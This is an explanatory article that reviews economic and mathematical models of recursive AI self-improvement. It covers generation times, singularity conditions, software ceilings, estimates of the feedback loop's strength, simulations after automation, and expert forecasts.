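| Length of each round | 10 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | never |
| 1/n years for the nth round | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | 14.4 years | never |
| 1/n² years for the nth round | 1.55 years | 1.64 years | 1.64 years | 1.64 years |
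| Half the previous round | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

The halving example also shows how little we can learn about real systems from a predicted infinity. With less than a day of the two years left, ten rounds have finished and capability has risen by only ten units. The rest of the increase happens in that last day, in rounds that take hours, then seconds, then less time than any physical process.

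### Growth that outpaces every exponential

In Jones's equation with full automation, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity at a finite date. There is nothing in between. Ord points out that this comes from the form of the equation, and gives a counterexample:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which rises with A, so A grows faster than any exponential. But log A grows only exponentially, so the number of zeros in A doubles at regular intervals. If the number of zeros doubles every year, A goes from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million in three years. A remains finite however long this continues.

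For any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date of the singularity, the point where A becomes infinite:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)

The total is infinite for A log A, but finite for A(log A)² and even for A^1.001. Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that such cases are rare in continuous models, since slightly steeper diminishing returns would rule them out. But if improvement comes in rounds with a minimum length, strong returns normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

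This makes it hard to recognise a coming singularity from data. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 300-fold in a year but would never become infinite in a finite time. Shrinking doubling times don't prove that a singularity is coming either. In the example where capability squares each year, the average doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then three, although every round still takes a year. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

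### Cycles of seconds, months and decades

Some cycles are already very short. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software around its language model, in seconds. Designing a better pretraining method takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print the finest patterns on chips could take decades, though that cycle improves hardware rather than software.

The fast cycles cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Ord thinks that an agent which keeps redesigning its scaffold, with the model unchanged, would soon run out of improvements. Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine are consistent with this. In one run, using a different language model helped more than 80 rounds of self-editing did. The speed of the whole loop therefore depends largely on how quickly developers can train a new model.

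Davidson examines the effect of retraining in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training a leading model took about three months at the time. He assumes that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using one more doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software rather than five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer but doesn't stop.

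Retraining matters more when the loop is very explosive and less when returns are modest. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two. Davidson's figure of five doublings corresponds to an r of about 2.5. With his overall median of 1.2, the same formula gives about 20 doublings, which retraining raises to 21. But 20 doublings are a millionfold improvement, so progress would hardly be accelerating even without retraining.

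The calculation exaggerates the delay by treating research and training as separate steps, although researchers can keep working while a model trains. But it also assumes that developers can use better algorithms to shorten training in proportion. If too much of the work has to happen in sequence, retraining could slow the loop much more.

Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while training runs are still long, and software progress immediately becomes about ten times as fast. In the versions with retraining, half of the computing power is used to continually retrain the AI. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in the model.

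| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With a 100-day training run, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. The effect is much larger than 20% because developers in this scenario haven't had time to shorten their training runs in advance. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter first, or AI improves a lot without training a new model from scratch, through post-training and running faster.

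The simulations don't contradict Ord, because the AI in them retrains continuously, with no minimum generation time. The dates at which they reach infinity are better read as rough estimates of how long an acceleration could last before some limit stops it.

### What happens when rounds stop getting shorter

Ord expects the generation time to have a floor, and describes how an explosion might unfold if it does. At first, capability grows exponentially at a speed set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

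Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles capability, the first round takes a year, and each later round is 20% shorter than the one before. With no minimum length, infinitely many rounds would fit into five years. If no round can take less than a month, the shrinking stops after 12 rounds, or about 56 months. Capability then doubles every month, growing more than 4,000-fold a year until the ceiling starts to matter. A minimum round length therefore rules out a singularity but can still allow extremely rapid progress.

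This example, like Ord's main scenario, assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same amount. He finds this plausible but has no measurements to support it. If improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, the gain per round shrinks and growth slows long before the ceiling. If the gains per round keep growing, progress stays faster than exponential even if every round takes the same time. Ord's phases describe what an explosion could look like, but in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that self-improvement probably wouldn't set one off.

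### How far software is from its limits

No program could make a pocket calculator as capable as a top human expert, so any given hardware must limit how capable its software can become. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how far away that limit will be when AI first becomes able to do all of AI research.

They start with one estimate that everything a person learns in a lifetime takes about 10^24 operations in the brain. As a "very toy calculation", they suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research needs 10^28 operations of training and then works as efficiently as a human expert. Its training would be 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. Both figures are uncertain, so they use a range of 100 to a million times less efficient.

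Human learning is probably far from the limit too. Davidson and Houlden guess how much each of several changes could improve on it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of this size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Studying only material relevant to the job | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3- to 100-fold |
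| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer than others | 3- to 10-fold |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3- to 30-fold |
| Copies that share information directly instead of through language | 3- to 10-fold |

Together, these gains multiply to between about 7,000-fold and 90 trillion-fold. Davidson and Houlden think the upper figure is extremely high and may count some gains twice, so they reduce it to 10 billion-fold. After adding the gap between AI and human learning, they conclude that software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

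The two ends of this range differ by a factor of ten billion, and most of the individual figures are guesses. The largest is based on the Chinchilla rule for training language models, under which a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per weight. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, if it processes one per second. By the Chinchilla rule, the same computation would be better used to train a network over a thousand times smaller on over a thousand times as much data. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and the gain would depend on having that much useful data.

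History doesn't provide much support either. The 700-fold fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 took seven years and a rapidly growing research effort, and even the low end of the range requires a further gain over a thousand times as large. The estimate therefore relies on the comparison with brains, though such gains may still be possible, since researchers have been improving language models for only a short time.

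Even the low end would leave a lot of room above the human level. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast.

A ceiling can also slow progress long before software reaches it. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero at the limit, though more slowly than in Davidson's adjustments to the historical estimates. Their central values are a starting r of 1.2 and a limit 11 orders of magnitude away. With these values, r drops below 1 after about a 70-fold improvement, which is a sixth of the way to the limit on a logarithmic scale.

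With a simple S-curve, there would be almost no such warning. In the standard equation, the growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when A is far below K. When A has reached a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%. Davidson and Houlden accept that their own assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, or they might collapse much earlier.

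### Ceilings below the superhuman level

The estimate starts from an AI that can already match human researchers, but progress could also level off before AI gets that far. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, and the human brain is a useful guide to how high they are because it is proof that physics allows human-level intelligence with modest resources.

| What sets the ceiling | Why progress would stop there | Could it be below the best human experts? |
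|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict chaotic events | No, because people face the same limits |
| Available resources | The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it is slow | No, because a brain needs very little energy |
| The type of hardware | The best silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows | Unlikely with a large stock of chips |
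| The type of algorithm | The best neural network may be far worse than the best possible software | Possibly, for intellectual work as a whole |
| Training data | Existing data leave out much unwritten and context-dependent knowledge | Yes, in some fields |
| The starting AI | Its own weaknesses may stall the process early | Yes |

Neural networks already play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so not all tasks have a human-level ceiling for this type of algorithm. But success at individual tasks doesn't show that neural networks can surpass experts in all intellectual work, and Ord's doubts about fields without automatic checking apply here.

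Data could also be a ceiling in some fields, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage would slow an explosion without stopping it. Its reasons are that reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data, and that better software by definition needs less data for the same capabilities. Neither fully replaces data that someone has to collect, such as the results of drug trials.

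The weaknesses of the starting AI are harder to assess. An AI might be excellent at speeding up existing code but unable to invent the new method it needs to go further. A growing system could also become so complicated that each change causes as many problems as it solves. Ord notes that either problem could end an intelligence explosion far below the best possible system, and that different starting points could lead to different final levels.

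### Growth spurts

Progress can also come in spurts that stall because AI helps with only part of the work. In the earlier example of a training run with two processes, suppose each uses 1 unit of compute. If AI cuts the first process's compute to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain. The gain cannot exceed 2-fold until the second process improves as well.

Cunningham and colleagues express overall efficiency A in terms of the efficiencies of the two processes:

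1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The size of the spurt depends on how much of the original cost AI can reduce. The limit is 10-fold if AI can help with 90% of the cost, but only about 1.1-fold if it can help with 10%.

A stall of this kind isn't a permanent ceiling. Once the first process is a thousand times cheaper, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the second. If a later model makes the second process ten times cheaper, the total falls from 1.001 to 0.101, almost a tenfold gain. The same tenfold improvement to the first process brought only a 1.8-fold gain. Progress could therefore come in bursts separated by slow periods, and a measurement taken during a burst would overstate the loop's long-run strength.

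Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with designing new types of network. This could be a serious limitation, because Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the pretraining gains they could explain up to 2023 to a new type of network, the transformer. Because each test of a new design takes chips and time, the slow periods between bursts of progress could be long.

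## Estimates of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues tentatively concluded that the loop can't yet sustain itself, based on a September 2026 calculation that multiplies the available figures for each part of the loop. Other economists have simulated what happens once AI does all the research.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

The calculation uses three factors. Acceleration sustains itself if:

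return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled every year. The efficiency figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pretraining and only models up to 2023. For research effort, Cunningham and colleagues average the growth in staff and in experiment compute, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff and compute have each roughly tripled every year, so the weights hardly affect the average.

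This average leaves out the computing power used to run AIs as researchers, because nobody publishes what companies spend on it. The omission could soon matter, because OpenAI's internal use of AI for coding has grown so fast. If this use made up 5% of research spending and kept growing 100-fold every six months, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year and the return would fall to about 0.7.

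The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, where capability is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This estimate comes from comparing many models' scores with the natural logarithm of their training compute, and it means that doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency adds just as much, and they consider this factor the best measured of the three. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs. If efficiency gains on fixed hardware were worth only half as much as extra compute, the factor would be about 3.3.

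There is almost no evidence on the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would need to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

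The threshold can also be expressed as the extra research effort needed to gain one ECI point. If efficiency triples every year, better software adds about seven points a year, and companies have had to triple their research effort each year to keep up that pace. Each point therefore takes about 15% more effort. If each new point makes AI useful enough to supply that extra effort, progress continues at the same pace with no growth in staff or chips, and if it supplies more, progress speeds up.

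To estimate how much each point actually adds to productivity, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be about 12-fold to reach the threshold. The comparison is loose because the staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

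### How much the verdict depends on the inputs

The next table applies the same formula to other published rates of efficiency growth. Only the 3-fold row is Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation. In every row, research effort still triples each year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% | no |
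| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | no |
| 7-fold | 1.8 | 9% | borderline |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | yes |

The conclusion reverses when efficiency growth reaches about 7-fold a year, well within the range of published estimates. However, the 10-fold row doesn't fit the other inputs very well. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year and the 6.5 figure were right, software alone would add 15 ECI points a year. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 took well over a year, so software would have to account for essentially all of them. If larger training runs also contributed, then either efficiency grew more slowly or each gain in efficiency adds fewer points. Either would push the threshold back above 7%.

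The 9% is probably too high as well. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point. Ho and Whitfill also estimated that labour accounts for only a third of research effort at OpenAI. If that share is right, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

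METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic implies a similar figure. If AI raised the pace of progress from about 1.2 times its earlier level to 2 times that level, the 1.7-fold gain works out to about 3% per point over 16 points. This assumes that the pace rises in proportion to research effort. The models in that review were probably more than 16 points better, which would make the figure lower. At 3%, the loop falls short in every row of the table.

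All of these figures are averages, but the loop's present strength depends on what the most recent points added. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last four points would have added about 17% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

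They also suggest a way to estimate the missing factor from spending. Studies of the trade-off between training a model more and running it for longer imply that one more ECI point has the same effect as about 15–30% more AI labour. If companies spend sensibly, that extra labour raises research effort in proportion to AI labour's share of the research budget. With a share of 10%, one more point raises research effort by only 1.5–3%. For one point to raise it by 15%, AI labour would have to take up at least half of all research spending, and essentially all of it if a point is equivalent to only 15% more labour.

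This estimate has its own problems, since the trade-off studies are from 2023 and used different tasks and models. But it doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. Companies also already know how much they spend on running AI researchers, and publishing that figure would improve the calibration a lot.

### Faster algorithms without broader ability

Even a loop that passed the threshold might accelerate only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a self-sustaining acceleration in the broad capabilities useful in the rest of the economy.

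In their model, broad capabilities accelerate only if:

total strength of the loop + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in efficiency. The second term is the percentage change in pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%, so it is negative if efficiency gains become less useful outside AI research.

For example, suppose the loop has a strength of 1.3 and the second term is −0.5. The sum is 0.8, so broad capabilities improve more and more slowly even though algorithms improve faster and faster. By the time efficiency has risen 16-fold, its growth rate has more than doubled but pass-through has fallen to a quarter, so broad capabilities are improving at a little over half their original pace.

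The line between the two kinds isn't sharp. The narrow group would probably include most programming and much of mathematics, where computers can check the results, as well as AI research. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving long-standing mathematical problems and making breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow. A narrow system could discover something that removes the distinction, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it.

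This possibility affects how to interpret the calibration, because benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, so an ECI score probably measures narrow capabilities better than broad ones. Even if the loop passed 15% per point, we would need other evidence to conclude that AI was about to become superhuman at intellectual work in general.

### Loops through several kinds of research

Two loops can accelerate together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Better training methods make models more capable, and better methods of running them let the same chips support more AI researchers. Suppose a 1% improvement in either kind of method raises the pace of further improvements of that kind by 0.8% and of the other kind by 0.3%. Alone, each loop has a strength of 0.8 and slows down. If both kinds of method improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 1.1%, so progress accelerates.

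Cunningham and colleagues derive a general version of this result in an appendix, but they doubt that the second loop currently adds much, citing how agents levelled off in METR's NanoGPT test. If extra AI labour soon stops producing better training methods, the link between the two loops is weak. With links of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the example's total is 0.9 and both loops fizzle out.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, by analogy with the number of people each infected person infects. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. When companies share improvements, the number for the whole industry can exceed 1 even if each company's own number is below 1. Measuring the loop inside a single company could therefore understate its strength, although companies have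 good reason to keep their best methods secret, which would limit this sharing.

As in Jones's equation, more productive research speeds up progress without changing whether that progress is self-amplifying. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled therefore doesn't prove that the number exceeds 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

Davidson and colleagues extend the idea to the whole economy. In their model, research in one sector can make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together these effects outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

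The model behind that result includes the other sectors and the extra money, so the result isn't evidence that software can do it alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop would be enough by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The hardware loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration, but they would take longer to have an effect because they need factories. If software progress slowed down, AI progress could still speed up again later.

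Most of these models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results. If AI research could be split into only 10,000 useful tasks at a time, any copies of an AI researcher beyond the first 10,000 would have nothing to do. Faster or cleverer copies would still help, and the article still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, though possibly a later one.

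### Simulating the first years after automation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought starts when AI can do all of AI research and keeps the stock of chips fixed. They assume AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. This raises research labour 900-fold, but progress speeds up by much less because of scarce experiments and duplicated work.

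To estimate the initial speed-up, they combined several rough methods:

- Five AI researchers gave estimates for overall AI progress that averaged 5-fold, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10-fold for software, on the assumption that software accounts for half of all progress.
- When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total for software came to 28-fold.
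- Other researchers guessed that they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which implies a speed-up of about 21-fold.
- In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times as fast, for a total of about 15-fold.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range of 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements. They then ran the model many times with random values for this speed-up, the return to research, the distance to the limits of software, and how much researchers duplicate one another's work. The middle column shows their results. The last column, which isn't theirs, shows the odds if software progress continued at its initial faster pace, with no feedback and no ceiling.

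| Overall AI progress, at recent rates | Simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth within a year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth within a year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years' worth within four months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop barely changes the first two rows. Three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress, so any speed-up that stays above 6-fold for a year is enough to produce it, and 60% of the assumed range is above 6-fold. In the full simulation, runs that accelerate roughly offset runs that slow down or approach the ceiling. The headline result, a 60% chance of three years' progress in one, therefore depends mostly on how much AI speeds up research at the start. The loop matters much more for the extreme outcomes in the last two rows.

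The calibration and the simulation are compatible. A loop that fizzles out can still start very fast, and the two describe different situations. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is self-sustaining while people still do much of the research, whereas Davidson and Houlden start after AI has replaced human researchers.

Readers criticised the simulation for being much more formal than its inputs justify. One asked why evolution's learning algorithm might be improved 3- to 30-fold rather than 300-fold or 3 million-fold. Davidson replied that he had asked people with relevant knowledge to guess, and conceded that this estimate was especially ungrounded. He also reran the model with a higher ceiling, allowing software to get up to 16 orders of magnitude better than human learning instead of 10. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the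 chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed.

The criticism is fair, but a vaguer estimate would have rested on the same guesses and made them harder to see. A more serious weakness is that the model counts better data as part of software but does not represent how AI would obtain it. Davidson accepted this as one of the model's biggest flaws. The model also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute at exactly 1, and a lower value would make the most dramatic outcomes less likely.

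Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over the research gradually over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one year was about the same, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. They attribute the rise mainly to assuming higher returns to research and a more distant ceiling, because this simulation starts earlier, when software is less advanced.

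### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of what will happen are lower. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, growing three times as fast means a thousandfold increase in a year, which Davidson and Houlden count as three years of progress.

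Their 60% assumes that AI has already automated AI research and that nobody slows it down, so it isn't directly comparable. If full automation gives a 60% chance of such an acceleration and nothing else could cause one, the experts' 20% implies about a one-in-three chance that automation arrives early enough, and the superforecasters' 8% implies about one in eight.

Forecasters also have to consider obstacles that the models leave out. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that governments could restrict the use of new models. However, the forecasts in METR's pilot predate most of the evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so the same people might give higher numbers now.

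In May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. This forecast is about autonomy and doesn't imply that progress will accelerate.
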